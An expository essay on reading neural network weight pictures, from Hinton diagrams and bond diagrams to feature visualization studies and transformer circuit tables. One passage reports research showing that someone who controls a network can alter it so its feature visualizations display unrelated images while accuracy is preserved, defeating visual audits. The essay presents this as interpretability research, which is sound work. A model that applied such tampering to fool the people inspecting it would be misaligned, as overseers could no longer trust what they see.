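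A white square on black looks larger than a black square of the same size on white. *Evidence for the intrinsically nonlinear nature of receptive fields in vision* reproduces this effect, called the irradiation illusion, with a model of visual processing. *Neuronal nonlinearity explains greater visual spatial resolution for darks than lights* (2014) traces a related effect to cells early in the visual pathway. Cells that respond to darkness do so roughly in proportion to the drop in brightness, while cells that respond to light reach their limit after a small increase. The faint blur around a white shape could therefore produce nearly as strong a response as the shape itself, making the shape look bigger.

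A Hinton diagram differs from the classic illusion because its white and black squares share one grey background. In experiments with circles, however, lighter ones looked larger than darker ones even on the same background, so the shared grey may not remove the effect. If the same is true of squares in a grid, readers will overestimate the excitatory weights, drawn in white, and underestimate the inhibitory ones, drawn in black. Nobody appears to have tested this on Hinton diagrams, so the size of the error is unknown. A cautious reader can redraw the matrix with every sign reversed. If white seemed to dominate the first picture, black should dominate the second just as clearly.

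### One scale for each panel, or one for all

A square shows a weight's size only relative to w_max, the weight that fills a cell. Suppose one hidden unit has input weights of 0.1, −0.3 and 0.5, and another has 1, −3 and 5. If the program sets w_max separately for each unit, their diagrams look identical, although the second unit's weights are ten times as large. The R package gghinton scales panels separately by default. According to its *Hinton diagrams for ggplot2*, users have to choose the "global" setting to compare panels on the same scale.

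Pictures of one network at several stages of training have the same problem. If all the weights triple between two stages and the program rescales each picture, the growth isn't visible. Rounding w_max up to a power of two, as the common Python functions do, can also make a weight appear to change when it hasn't. When the largest weight grows from 3.9 to 4.1, w_max jumps from 4 to 8. The square for an unchanged weight of 1 then shrinks from a quarter of its cell to an eighth, as if the connection had weakened.

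When all the squares share a common scale, one extreme weight shrinks the others. In a matrix where most weights are near 1 and one is 20, a weight of 1 covers 5% of its cell. A weight of 0.2 covers 1%, which is a square of 2 by 2 pixels in a cell 20 pixels wide. If the program rounds sides to whole pixels, it draws every weight from about 0.11 to 0.31 as that same square, so the reader cannot tell a weight from one nearly three times as large.

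Setting w_max to 2 would make the ordinary weights easy to see, but the extreme weight's square would overflow its cell unless the program cut it off at the edge. If squares are cut off, weights of 3 and 20 look the same, so the caption needs to give the limit.

### Many small weights against one large weight

Even when all the squares share a well-chosen scale, a reader can miss the combined effect of many small ones. For example, a unit might have one input with a weight of 5 and 400 inputs with weights of 0.05. If w_max is 5, the large weight's square fills its cell, while each small weight's square has a hundredth of that area and sides a tenth as long. But when all the inputs are on, the small weights add 400 × 0.05 = 20 to the unit's total, four times as much as the large weight.

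The drawing is accurate in that the small squares together have four times the white area of the big one. But that area is spread over 400 cells, each 99% grey, so most readers would see one white square on an almost empty grid.

How much a reader would miss depends on how the inputs vary. If each of the 400 inputs is on half the time, independently of the others, together they add 10 on average to the unit's total, with a standard deviation of only 0.5. They then act almost like a constant bias, and the big square is a good guide to what changes the total from one example to the next. If the inputs tend to go on and off together, as neighbouring pixels in a photograph often do, their sum can vary between 0 and 20 and have a much larger effect than the large weight. The diagram is the same in both cases. Printing the sums of the positive and negative weights separately beside each row would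 at least alert the reader to the combined size of the small weights.

### The order of rows and columns

Hidden units, unlike the pixels of an image, have no natural arrangement. Exchanging two hidden units, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. The nine hidden units of Hinton's digit network can therefore be drawn in 362,880 different orders, all equally correct. It means nothing that two similar units are side by side, or that two networks' diagrams differ in a particular cell.

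Order strongly affects what a reader notices. Here are the weights from four inputs to four hidden units, first in one order and then in another:

```
        1   2   3   4                1   3   2   4
A:      2  -2   2  -2        A:      2   2  -2  -2
B:     -2   2  -2   2        C:      2   2  -2  -2
C:      2  -2   2  -2        B:     -2  -2   2   2
D:     -2   2  -2   2        D:     -2  -2   2   2
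```

The two matrices show the same network with its inputs and units in a different order. In a Hinton diagram, the left matrix is a chequerboard, and a reader might think that the network alternates between neighbouring inputs. The right matrix has four solid blocks, which suggest two groups of inputs and two groups of units. If the inputs have no natural order, the alternation is an accident of numbering, but the groups are real, and only the arrangement on the right makes them obvious.

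*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) includes a figure whose arrangement makes the pattern in the weights visible. The network learned two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 12 people each and identical shapes. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has-aunt", it had to turn on the output units for the right people. Each person had a separate input unit, so the inputs contained no information about which people were alike. The 24 person inputs fed six hidden units, and the figure shows these 144 weights in six boxes.

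In each box, the English people are in the top row and each person's Italian counterpart is directly below. A unit that encodes nationality therefore shows a contrast between the rows, and Hinton found that unit 1 mainly encoded nationality. Most of the other units ignored nationality and responded similarly to each English person and their Italian counterpart, which a reader can check by comparing the upper and lower squares in each column. One of these units encoded a person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. Hinton calls the branch unit number 6 but labels it number 4 in *Connectionist Learning Procedures* (1989); the difference in numbering doesn't affect the interpretation.

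If Hinton had listed the people alphabetically, the nationality unit would be much harder to recognise. The list would begin with Alfonso, Andrew, Angela and Arthur, who alternate between Italian and English, and the nationality would change 11 times over the whole list. The box of a perfect nationality detector would look like an irregular mixture of black and white. The structure shared by the two family trees would be even harder to find, because Colin and Alfonso, who have the same place in their trees, would no longer be in the same column.

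An arrangement can also create a pattern. Sorting the rows of a matrix by their weights from input 1 makes the first column run smoothly from large white squares to large black ones, even if the weights are random. Hinton's layout is less open to this objection because it came from the family trees, not the trained weights. The network's behaviour also gave evidence that the pattern was real. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts in the trees and tested it on the other four. It got all four right in one run and three in another. In each of the four test cases shown in the paper, it also slightly activated the matching person in the other tree, as expected if the two families shared a code.

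The order in which units are drawn can also hide duplicates. Hinton used weight decay to make the weights easier to interpret, and noticed that it sometimes gave two units very similar weights, each half as large as a single unit would need. Decay splits a detector across two units for the same reason it splits weight evenly between identical inputs. If the two units are far apart in the figure, a reader may take them for two weaker detectors instead of one strong one.

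Hidden units are easier to label in the "knowledge-based" networks that Craven and Shavlik worked with. A set of roughly correct rules determines the connections and starting weights, so a person can arrange the units by the rules they came from, although training may change what each unit does.

### Network structure and learning over time

Wejchert and Tesauro objected that the squares of a Hinton diagram are only indirectly related to the structure of the network, and that the diagram gives a relatively poor picture of how the weights change during training. In response, they drew a bond diagram, which uses circles for units and triangles for weights. The area of each circle shows the unit's threshold. Positive weights are red and negative ones are blue. The length of a triangle normally shows the size of the weight, but the triangles can also show how fast the weights are changing.

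The trajectory diagram shows learning over time by reducing all the weights of a unit to one moving point. Each weight has its own direction in the plane, like a spoke of a wheel. The program treats each weight as an arrow along its spoke, adds the arrows and puts a dot where the sum ends. As training proceeds, the dots form a path, and the colour of each dot can show the network's error at that moment.

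Wejchert and Tesauro tried both displays on small networks. One learned the majority function, which is 1 when more than half of the inputs are on. Its bond diagram showed nearly equal positive weights and a large threshold to offset them. Another had to distinguish symmetric rows of inputs from antisymmetric ones, in which each input is the opposite of its mirror image. A single mirror-image pair is enough to tell them apart, and the diagram showed that the network used just one.

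In the general task, a network with six inputs and two hidden units had to separate symmetric rows from all others. The bond diagram showed the single-pair pattern repeated at three strengths, with the largest weights on the outer pair. In the network Rumelhart and colleagues described in 1986, the inner pair had the largest weights. Wejchert and Tesauro explain that the ranking of the pairs depends on the random starting weights, so the difference between the two networks has no special meaning.

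The moving pictures showed how the weights changed during training, which a single diagram of the final weights could not. The signs of the weights into the hidden units became fixed early, and only their relative sizes changed later. In successful runs, the paths of the two hidden units either matched or went in opposite directions. In unsuccessful runs, one unit usually followed a normal path while the other took a completely different one, because its weights had the wrong signs and training couldn't correct them. Wejchert and Tesauro suggested starting the units in the right directions but did not test this. They also didn't count the successful and unsuccessful runs, so the pattern is an observation from watching the display, not a measured result.

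A series of Hinton diagrams on a fixed scale could also have shown the signs settling early, much as Ackley and colleagues' three drawings showed a code developing. The trajectory diagram is more compact but loses more information, because many sets of weights lead to the same point. If six spokes are evenly spaced around the circle, six weights of 3 cancel and put the dot at the centre, just as six weights of zero would. The symmetry detector's weights of −1, 2, −4, 4, −2 and 1 put the dot at a distance of only 1 from the centre. Reversing all the signs moves the dot to the opposite side of the centre, which is why two opposite units follow mirror-image paths. The diagram is useful for comparing runs, but readers can't work out the individual weights from a dot's position.

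The bond diagram shows biases as circles and weights as triangles, and WPI's review found them hard to compare. In a majority network with five inputs of weight 2, the threshold must be between 4 and 6, since two active inputs should leave the output off and three should turn it on. To check this in a bond diagram, the reader has to compare the area of a circle with the combined length of three triangles. A Hinton diagram with a bias column uses squares for both biases and weights. The review also objected that large triangles take up a lot of space and that the bond diagram leaves out the units' activities, so it can't show how a network handles a particular example. Hinton diagrams of weights also leave out these activities.

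Network size is the most serious limit. On the workstation that Wejchert and Tesauro first used, the display could keep up with training only for networks with up to about 30 weights. A faster machine could handle larger networks, but they left those with tens of thousands of weights to other techniques. In *Opening the Black Box*, Tzeng and Ma (2005) considered both Hinton and bond diagrams impractical for large networks.

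Tzeng and Ma kept the lines between units but made the width of each line depend on the weights in both layers and on the data the user selects. The program omits the less important connections. Circle sizes show how much each hidden unit contributes to the result. In a network that found boundaries in a brain scan, they used the circles to choose four hidden units to remove. Removing them cut the computation needed for classification by 15% and changed the result by only about 0.5%. The display is easier to read partly because it omits connections, so it would be a poor way to find the combined effect of 400 small weights.

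Craven and Shavlik's 1992 survey covered Hinton, bond and trajectory diagrams, along with two displays of what units do. A hyperplane diagram shows the boundary in input space where a unit switches from off to on, and a response-function plot shows a unit's activity over a range of inputs. Readers of these two displays don't have to add up squares by eye, but the displays are easy to draw only for about two inputs.

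### Squares or colours?

Heat maps keep the grid but vary the squares' colour instead of their size. According to its 1995 manual, the SNNS simulator drew Hinton diagrams on black-and-white screens and squares of fixed size on colour screens. Bright green meant a large positive weight, bright red a large negative one and white a weight of zero, with lighter shades in between. Fixed squares remain visible when the cells are only a few pixels wide, but people who have trouble telling red from green could confuse positive and negative weights.

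The choice of colours can confuse any reader. WPI's review describes a program called QwikNet that used seven colours, from red for strong negative weights to magenta for strong positive ones. Readers could not guess the order without the key, and seven colours show each weight only roughly. Cleveland and McGill left hue out of their list of ways to show quantities because hues have no single order from small to large, and they thought hue might suit categories better. A Hinton diagram fits this advice because it uses black and white only for a weight's sign, which has two values.

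gghinton's *Why Hinton Diagrams?* makes the modern case for squares. Large weights stand out, weights near zero almost disappear, and the user doesn't have to choose a palette that colour-blind readers can understand. It also argues that people judge areas much more accurately than colour saturation, and cites Cleveland and McGill in support.

Their work supports only part of this argument. Cleveland and McGill's 1984 ranking, from most to least accurate, is:

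1. Position along a common scale
2. Position along separate but identical scales
3. Length, direction and angle
4. Area
5. Volume and curvature
6. Shading and colour saturation

Cleveland and McGill rank area above colour saturation, as does gghinton's version of their ranking. But gghinton's version also puts area above angle and slope, while Cleveland and McGill put angle and direction level with length and above area. Their order was partly a hypothesis, since neither of the two experiments in their 1984 article tested area or colour. The experiments, each with usable answers from 51 people, compared position with length and with angle. Errors for length were 1.4 to 2.5 times as large as errors for position, and errors for angle were about twice as large.

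Cleveland and McGill did include area in a later study, *An experiment in graphical perception*, which compared six kinds of judgement. Area came last, behind both kinds of position judgement, length, angle and slope. This counts against gghinton's claim that area judgements are "well-calibrated in human vision", but it doesn't contradict the preference for squares over heat maps, because the study didn't test colour. The study also found that accuracy depends on the distance between the two objects being compared, which casts doubt on gghinton's claim that squares are easy to compare across a matrix.

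One of gghinton's own examples is the question of whether 0.35 is more than twice 0.16, which is hard to judge from two shades of a colour. The true ratio is about 2.2. If perceived size grows as area to the power 0.7, the larger square in a Hinton diagram looks only 1.7 times the size of the smaller one, so a typical viewer would wrongly answer no. With an exponent of 0.9, the apparent ratio is just over 2.

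gghinton also acknowledges that other displays may be better for large matrices, for smooth variation such as temperature across a map, and for exact values. Neither squares nor colours would reveal the 400 small weights, which a heat map with the same maximum would draw at 1% of full colour. SNNS offered a simple way to get exact values from either of its displays: clicking on a square opened a small window with the weight and the two units it connected.

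## How did weight pictures carry over to deep vision networks?

Image recognition moved to networks with many layers around 2012, and researchers continued to draw their weights. They could draw first-layer weights as images almost exactly as before, because that layer's inputs are still pixels. Later layers take their inputs from other units, so researchers have pictured them by multiplying weight matrices to link a unit to the pixels, by searching for the image that activates a unit most, and by drawing the weights between units that already have labels.

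### First-layer filters

The restricted Boltzmann machine links these pictures to the displays of the 1980s. It is a Boltzmann machine with one visible layer, one hidden layer and no connections within either. In *Training Products of Experts* (2002), Hinton trained one with 500 hidden units on 8,000 images of handwritten digits, each 16 by 16 pixels. He drew the weights of 100 randomly chosen hidden units as small grey images on a common scale, with +2 as white and −2 as black. The random choice makes the figure a fairer sample of the layer than a few "typical" units would be. Some of the 100 units had a light centre and a dark surround or the reverse, some looked like pieces of pen stroke, and some resembled Gabor filters, which are patches of parallel light and dark stripes that fade towards the edge.

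A restricted Boltzmann machine uses the same weights to detect patterns in the pixels and to generate images. During generation, an active hidden unit changes the odds that each pixel is on, and a weight of 2 multiplies those odds by e², or about 7.4. In a second network, trained only on 2s, one unit had a light band next to a dark one and looked like an edge detector, but Hinton argues that it is better understood as a small correction to a template. If the other active units would draw a 2 whose loop is too tall, this unit erases the top of the loop, where its weights are black, and draws a line slightly lower, where they are white.

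By 2010 such pictures were a routine check on training. Hinton (2010), in *A Practical Guide to Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, recommends them whenever the visible units have a layout in space or time. The guide warns that using separate scales for different hidden units can be very misleading, and prefers grey to false colour, which is prettier but less informative. It also describes L1 decay, a form of weight decay that pushes every weight toward zero with the same force, whatever its size. Many weights then become exactly zero while a few grow large, and units trained on images often end up with small, local patches of weights that reflect the decay rule as well as the data.

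Hinton recommends a second display for finding stuck units that weight diagrams can't reveal. It is a grey grid that shows how likely each hidden unit is to be on for each training example. When learning works properly, the grid looks random, but a unit that never turns on leaves a visible line.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied weight pictures to a network trained on colour photographs. The network is convolutional, so many hidden units apply the same small filter to different parts of the image, as in the 1986 network for telling a T from a C. The first layer has 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels. Each position in a filter has three weights, for red, green and blue, so a program can draw the filter as a small colour picture. The pictures show stripes of many widths and orientations, along with coloured blobs.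 The researchers had split the network across two graphics processors with limited connections between them. In every training run, the 48 filters on one processor were mostly colourless and the 48 on the other were mostly coloured.

However, first-layer pictures are a poor basis for judging a whole network. Erhan and colleagues trained two kinds of three-layer network on small patches of natural images. In one kind, a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines, the first-layer filters lacked the clean local stripes found in the other, but some second-layer units did respond to such stripes. The researchers said they might have dismissed this network as a bad model if they had looked only at its first layer.

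### What changes after the first layer

A filter in the second layer of the 2012 network covers 5 by 5 positions and takes input from 48 channels, where a channel is the output of one first-layer filter across the whole image. Each position has 48 weights instead of three, for a total of 1,200. The channels don't correspond to colours, and their order is arbitrary. One could draw the filter as 48 small grids, one per channel, but a bright cell in the seventeenth would mean only that the unit responds to whatever first-layer filter 17 detects at that spot. Drawing all 256 filters in the layer would take 12,288 grids. In a fully connected network, where every unit receives input from the entire previous layer, the weights after the first layer have no spatial positions.

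### Multiplying weight matrices

Suppose a second-layer unit has weights v to the hidden units, and the hidden units have the weight matrix W to the pixels. If the hidden units were linear, the second-layer unit's total input for an image x would be

v(Wx) = (vW)x

The product vW has one number for each pixel, so a program can draw it as a weight image. It is the sum of the first-layer hidden units' weight images, each multiplied by the weight between that hidden unit and the unit being drawn. Erhan and colleagues describe how Honglak Lee and co-workers used such sums in 2008 and found what looked like corner detectors in a second layer. The same multiplication also works forwards, from a hidden unit to the outputs.

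Because hidden units are not linear, the product of the layers' weights can show nothing of what a network does. For example, suppose a network has two pixels and two rectified-linear hidden units. Unit A has weights 1 and −1, unit B has weights −1 and 1, and an output unit adds A and B with a weight of 1 each. The product is (1, −1) + (−1, 1) = (0, 0), which gives a blank picture.

| Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | A | B | Actual output | Output predicted from the product |
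|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output unit detects any difference between the pixels, but the product gives both pixels a weight of zero, as if the unit ignored them. The error arises because the product adds up the weights of A and B as if both were always on, when they are never on together. When only pixel 1 is on, the output depends on the pixels through A alone, with weights 1 and −1. When only pixel 2 is on, it depends on them through B alone, with weights −1 and 1. A picture of either pair of weights would be correct for its own case, but the product's blank picture is wrong in both.

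With sigmoid hidden units, the effect of a small change in the pixels is the same sum of weight images, but each image is also multiplied by the slope of its hidden unit's S-shaped curve. Erhan and colleagues note that vW therefore points in roughly the right direction as long as no hidden unit is saturated.

This cancellation also happens in trained networks. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Some of its units respond to fine texture on one side and smoothness on the other. Boundary detectors in the next layer combine these units and respond whichever side the fine texture is on. A unit for fine texture two layers back can therefore excite a boundary detector in one image and inhibit it in another. In the multiplied weights, which Voss and colleagues call expanded weights, the two effects cancel and the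 connection seems to be missing.

Erhan and colleagues also note that someone has to decide how many first-layer images to include in the sum, and that keeping only the few with the largest weights can give a misleading picture. They chose 100 by eye. The pictures seemed to show only parts of what the next method found, though the researchers had no objective way to compare the two.

### Searching for the best input

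Feature visualization doesn't draw the weights. It uses them to compute an image that strongly activates a chosen unit. Erhan and colleagues posed the problem as finding

x* = argmax h(x), subject to |x| = ρ

where h(x) is the unit's total input for the image x, and ρ is a fixed length. They started from random pixels, computed how h would change with each pixel, moved all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises h, and rescaled the image to the average length of the training images. They repeated this until h stopped rising.

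For a first-layer unit, the slope of h equals the weights w for every image, so each step adds more of the weight image. The search ends at ρw/|w|, which is the familiar template scaled to length ρ. In higher layers the slope changes with the image, so the search follows a curved path and could end at different peaks from different starting points.

Erhan and colleagues found mostly the same pattern for a unit from nine random starts. In networks trained on digits, some third-layer units produced shapes like rough digits. When the researchers fed each unit's best image to the other units, it mostly activated the unit it was made for. These results came from networks that worked on digits or 12-by-12-pixel patches. With 20-by-20-pixel patches, different starts no longer led to the same image, and the researchers suspected that the method had worked only because the earlier digits and patches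 were simple.

Later work on larger images needed extra constraints. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) introduced several in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* because earlier searches had produced less recognisable pictures. Others blurred the image during the search or required it to excite the unit even after small shifts. Chris Olah and colleagues' widely used 2017 method adjusts the strengths of wave patterns across the whole image instead of separate pixels. Such constraints make the result easier to recognise, but they also reflect the researcher's preferences about what an image should look like. A viewer can't tell which parts of the picture come from the network.

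Supporters of feature visualization argue that it separates what makes a unit respond from what usually appears alongside it. The photographs that most excite a unit may all show dogs' faces, although the unit responds only to the eyes. Feature visualization starts from noise and searches for an image that excites the unit, so the result need not include the rest of the face.

### Drawing weights between labelled units

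The third approach is to go back to drawing the weights, with feature visualizations as labels. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a circuit as a set of features and the weighted connections between them. To draw one, Voss and colleagues choose a unit, find the input channels with the largest weights to it, and draw the weights from each channel as a small grid of positions. A feature visualization at each end of the grid shows what the sending and receiving units respond to. Voss and colleagues compare the feature visualizations to the variable names a programmer makes up while working out what a compiled program does.

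A second kind of drawing combines the weights at each position into one list across all the input channels and shows a feature visualization for that combination. For a unit that detects cars, the pictures show windows in the upper positions and wheels below them. The drawing summarises a filter with hundreds of channels, but it fails when the unit responds to several unrelated things at the same position.

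Voss and colleagues also suggest a quick check that needs no labels. Non-negative matrix factorization, which summarises a large table by a few groups of entries that tend to occur together, can reduce all the input channels to three groups. Drawing these in red, green and blue gives a picture much like that of a first-layer filter. The pictures show whether a unit's weights have any spatial structure, but don't explain what the unit does. They also showed that the weights in the last few layers form horizontal bands in networks that average over all positions at the end.

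A unit for black-and-white centres in InceptionV1 shows how the methods work together. Its five strongest inputs from the previous layer are units that distinguish black and white from colour. It is hard to see from these labels alone why the unit combines five similar detectors. Voss and colleagues therefore multiplied the weights through to an earlier layer and drew the 18 largest results in two groups. Together, these show that the unit detects an absence of colour in the middle of its field. The multiplied weights helped here because the five inputs work in the same direction, whereas the boundary detector's inputs oppose each other. The account rests on weights and labels, and the article describes no test on images with coloured and colourless centres.

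Voss and colleagues usually draw only the largest weights. They acknowledge that a long tail of small weights remains and that they don't know how much these matter. Their drawings could therefore obscure the combined effect of many small weights. An ordinary Hinton diagram can do the same, although it at least shows small weights as small squares.

### Can people predict a unit's response?

A misleading feature visualization makes any circuit diagram that uses it as a label misleading too. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether the pictures help people predict what a unit will do. They took a photograph that strongly excites a unit of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a square of uniform colour over a different part. One square lowered the unit's activity as much as possible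 and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the unit more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Each participant first saw nine reference images of one kind, or none. The main analysis used 50 online participants for each condition, plus two of the researchers as experts.

| Reference images | Accuracy of online participants |
|---|---|
| None | about 60% |
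| Feature visualizations | about 67% |
| Photographs that strongly excite the unit, alone, mixed with visualizations or partly blurred | about 66% to 67% |

People did better than chance without any reference images, perhaps because they guessed that covering the main object would matter most. Feature visualizations raised accuracy by about seven percentage points, and photographs helped about as much. The experts performed similarly. Because the task asked people to predict the effect of covering part of an image, these results count against the claim that visualizations are better at isolating causes. In an earlier experiment by the same group, where people chose between two different photographs, natural examples helped more than synthetic ones.

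*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports the same covered-square test with a newer method, MACO, which fixes the strengths of an image's wave patterns at values typical of photographs and adjusts only their alignment. The test had 174 participants, three networks, and four conditions: the 2017 method, two versions of MACO, and no pictures. The condition significantly affected how often people chose correctly. But no group saw natural photographs, so the result doesn't show that better visualizations help more than photographs.

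### Visualizations that don't match behaviour on photographs

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that someone who controls a network can make its feature visualizations show almost anything. They altered InceptionV1 so that the search for the input that most activates a unit led to an unrelated picture, such as the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%. In another network, they made all 512 units of a layer produce nearly the same visualization without any loss of accuracy. Both alterations relied on the large difference between photographs and the images produced during the search. An auditor who receives a network from someone else therefore can't rely on its visualizations alone.

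Few networks will contain such a trick, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered InceptionV1. For each class, such as cats, they visualized the output unit and compared the activity this image caused in every layer with the activity caused by photographs. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and two of different classes score 0. The visualizations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, where a cat photograph's activity was about as different from a cat visualization's as from a pizza photograph's. Their scores rose only in the last third.

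Some difference in the earliest layers is unsurprising, because a visualization has unnatural colours and textures. The low scores in the middle layers are harder to explain that way, because units there respond to parts of objects, which a good picture of a cat should share with photographs of cats. The test covered one method and only output units, so it doesn't show that visualizations of hidden units fail in the same way.

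Geirhos and colleagues also proved that one can infer little about a function's other values from its highest and lowest points. For example, two linear units could each read two pixels, one with weights 3 and 1 and the other with weights 1 and 3. If pixels range from 0 to 1, both units reach their maximum of 4 when both pixels are on and their minimum of 0 when both are off. Nobody could tell the units apart from these inputs, but with only the first pixel on, the first unit's total is 3 and the second's is 1. A search over inputs of fixed length would distinguish them because it returns the weights, but this depends on knowing that the units are linear.

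The proof concerns guarantees that hold for every function of a given type, so visualizations may still be useful for the particular functions that training produces. Geirhos and colleagues still consider visualizations useful for exploring a network, but advise against using them to confirm a hypothesis.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found in *VITAL* that the 2017 method and MACO mostly produced repetitive, hard-to-recognise patterns on recent architectures. Their method, VITAL, adjusts an image until the activities it causes across several layers are distributed like those of real photographs, instead of maximising the unit's activity. For an output unit, the photographs come from the unit's own class. For hidden units, VITAL also gives more weight to activity that matters to the chosen unit, so that grass, for example, doesn't appear in the picture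 of a unit that detects ears.

Görgün and colleagues measured how recognisable the pictures were by giving them to CLIP, a separate model that matches images with descriptions. The table shows how often CLIP's first choice was the correct class.

| Images | Made from ResNet50 | Made from ViT-L-16 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| MACO | 12.9% | 3.9% |
| VITAL | 66.6% | 68.2% |
| Real photographs, for comparison | 69.1% | 64.8% |

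In a study with 58 people, VITAL's pictures also got higher ratings, and the words people chose to describe them were closer to the correct class. These are large improvements in recognisability, but VITAL steers its pictures towards the features of real photographs of the class, so some of the resemblance may come from those photographs rather than from what the unit relies on. The participants judged whether a picture matched a word or reference images and described what they saw, but they didn't have to predict how the unit would respond to a new image.

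Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a fault in an older prediction test, in which people see images that excite a unit strongly and weakly, then choose which of two new images excites it. They replaced the strongly exciting images with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about what it detects. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for another network, ViT-B/32, probably by ruling out the image that resembled the weakly exciting ones. ResNet-50 had seemed easier to interpret in the original test, with 83% against 80%, but ViT-B/32's score was further above its new baseline.

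Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two other tasks. Participants either clicked where they expected a feature to be active in a new photograph or described the feature in words. The features were directions in a layer's activity instead of single units, because a unit often takes part in several features. The main analysis covered 377 people and six networks. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, the median score was 86 for a network trained on labelled photographs and between 71 and 80 for four newer general-purpose networks of about the same size. People were most confident in their descriptions of features from DINOv2, the network with the lowest clicking score, so a picture can evidently make viewers feel strongly that they understand a feature without helping them predict what it does.

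Participants saw a MACO visualization, nine photographs and nine heat maps together, so we can't tell from the scores how much the visualization contributed. None of these experiments has shown that feature visualizations help people predict a unit's response better than photographs that strongly excite the unit. No one has yet compared VITAL's recognisable pictures with such photographs. A covered-square test could do this by showing VITAL's pictures to one group and the photographs to another.

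## Can the weights of a language model be read from a picture?

A reader can interpret a weight only if they know what both of its ends represent. In ALVINN's weight images, each input was a pixel or a range value, and the output weights led to steering directions. In a language model, only the inputs and outputs have known meanings. The inputs are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the outputs are scores for every token that could come next. In between, the model works with long lists of numbers, and most positions in these lists have no meaning of their own.

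### Squares that change when nothing else does

Most current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream through one set of weights and adds its results back through another. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that rotating the stream together with all the matrices that read from it or write to it would not change the model's behaviour.

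Suppose a language model's residual stream has two dimensions. An early unit writes to it with weights 3 and 0, and a later unit reads from it with weights 0.5 and 2. The early unit's effect on the later one is 3 × 0.5 + 0 × 2 = 1.5. If we rotate both pairs of weights by 45 degrees, the writing weights become 2.12 and 2.12, the reading weights become −1.06 and 1.77, and the effect is still 1.5. But the Hinton diagram changes. The writing weight that was 0 now appears as a large square, and the reading weight that was 0.5 changes from a white square to a black one. Both diagrams are correct, so a reader can't infer the early unit's effect from the colour of one square.

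The rotation does not change the product of the writing and reading weights. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights, which can link two layers that are far apart. Researchers who multiplied weight matrices in vision networks had to ignore the nonlinear hidden units between them. The residual stream only adds layer outputs together, so here the product describes the direct path between two layers exactly, apart from a rescaling step that many transformers include.

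### Tables from tokens to tokens

If a path starts and ends at tokens, its virtual weights have a known meaning at both ends. The shortest such path skips all the layers. The matrix W_E maps tokens into the stream and W_U maps the stream to scores for the next token, so the product W_U W_E shows how each token directly affects the score of each possible next token. Elhage and colleagues found that this path often helps predict pairs that general grammar rules would not, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

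The other paths go through attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head has two matrices, W_Q and W_K, that set how strongly it draws on each earlier token, and two more, W_V and W_O, that set what it then adds to the stream. In a model with a single attention layer and no other layers, multiplying everything out gives two tables for each head:

attention table = W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E

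effect table = W_U W_O W_V W_E

The attention table has a row for each current token and a column for each earlier token. The effect table has a column for each earlier token and a row for each possible next token.

Reading these tables can reveal otherwise puzzling mistakes. Suppose a head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely. Its attention table must link "in" and "at" to "keep", and its effect table must link "keep" to "mind" and "bay". Because each table links only two words at a time, the head also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such unwanted combinations in their models.

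The tables are far too large to draw as Hinton diagrams. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. If each cell were 20 pixels wide, the diagram would be a million pixels wide, about the width of 260 high-resolution screens. A model with 12 heads would need 24 such diagrams.

Elhage and colleagues listed the largest entries and found that most heads mainly copied. A token that appeared earlier in the text raised its own score wherever it could plausibly come next. The lists have gaps, because an entry can be near zero when another head already performs the same function. Entries in different rows of the attention table also can't be compared, because the earlier tokens share a fixed total of attention.

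To summarise a whole table, the researchers used eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a combination of tokens that the table turns into a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. A positive eigenvalue means that a group of tokens raises its own scores, as copying would. A random table should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, but in 10 of the 12 heads of one model the eigenvalues were mostly positive. This is strong evidence of copying, though Elhage and colleagues warn that it isn't proof. The following table for two tokens has eigenvalues of 1 and 2, yet the −1 in the bottom right corner means that the second token lowers its own score:

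```
4   -3
2   -1
```

Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression from its weights. They can explain how the model works, but it is too large for anyone to keep in mind. They also left out the layers of hidden units that ordinary transformers have between their attention layers, and had much less success in understanding those.

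### Five features in two dimensions

Hidden units in language models rarely correspond to a single recognisable feature of the text. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues produced superposition in a very small network and displayed the result as a signed grid.

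The network squeezes a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU is the rectified-linear function, which turns negative numbers into 0. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. The product WᵀW has a row and a column for every feature, so each entry relates two known features. If the network recovered every feature perfectly, this matrix would have 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere.

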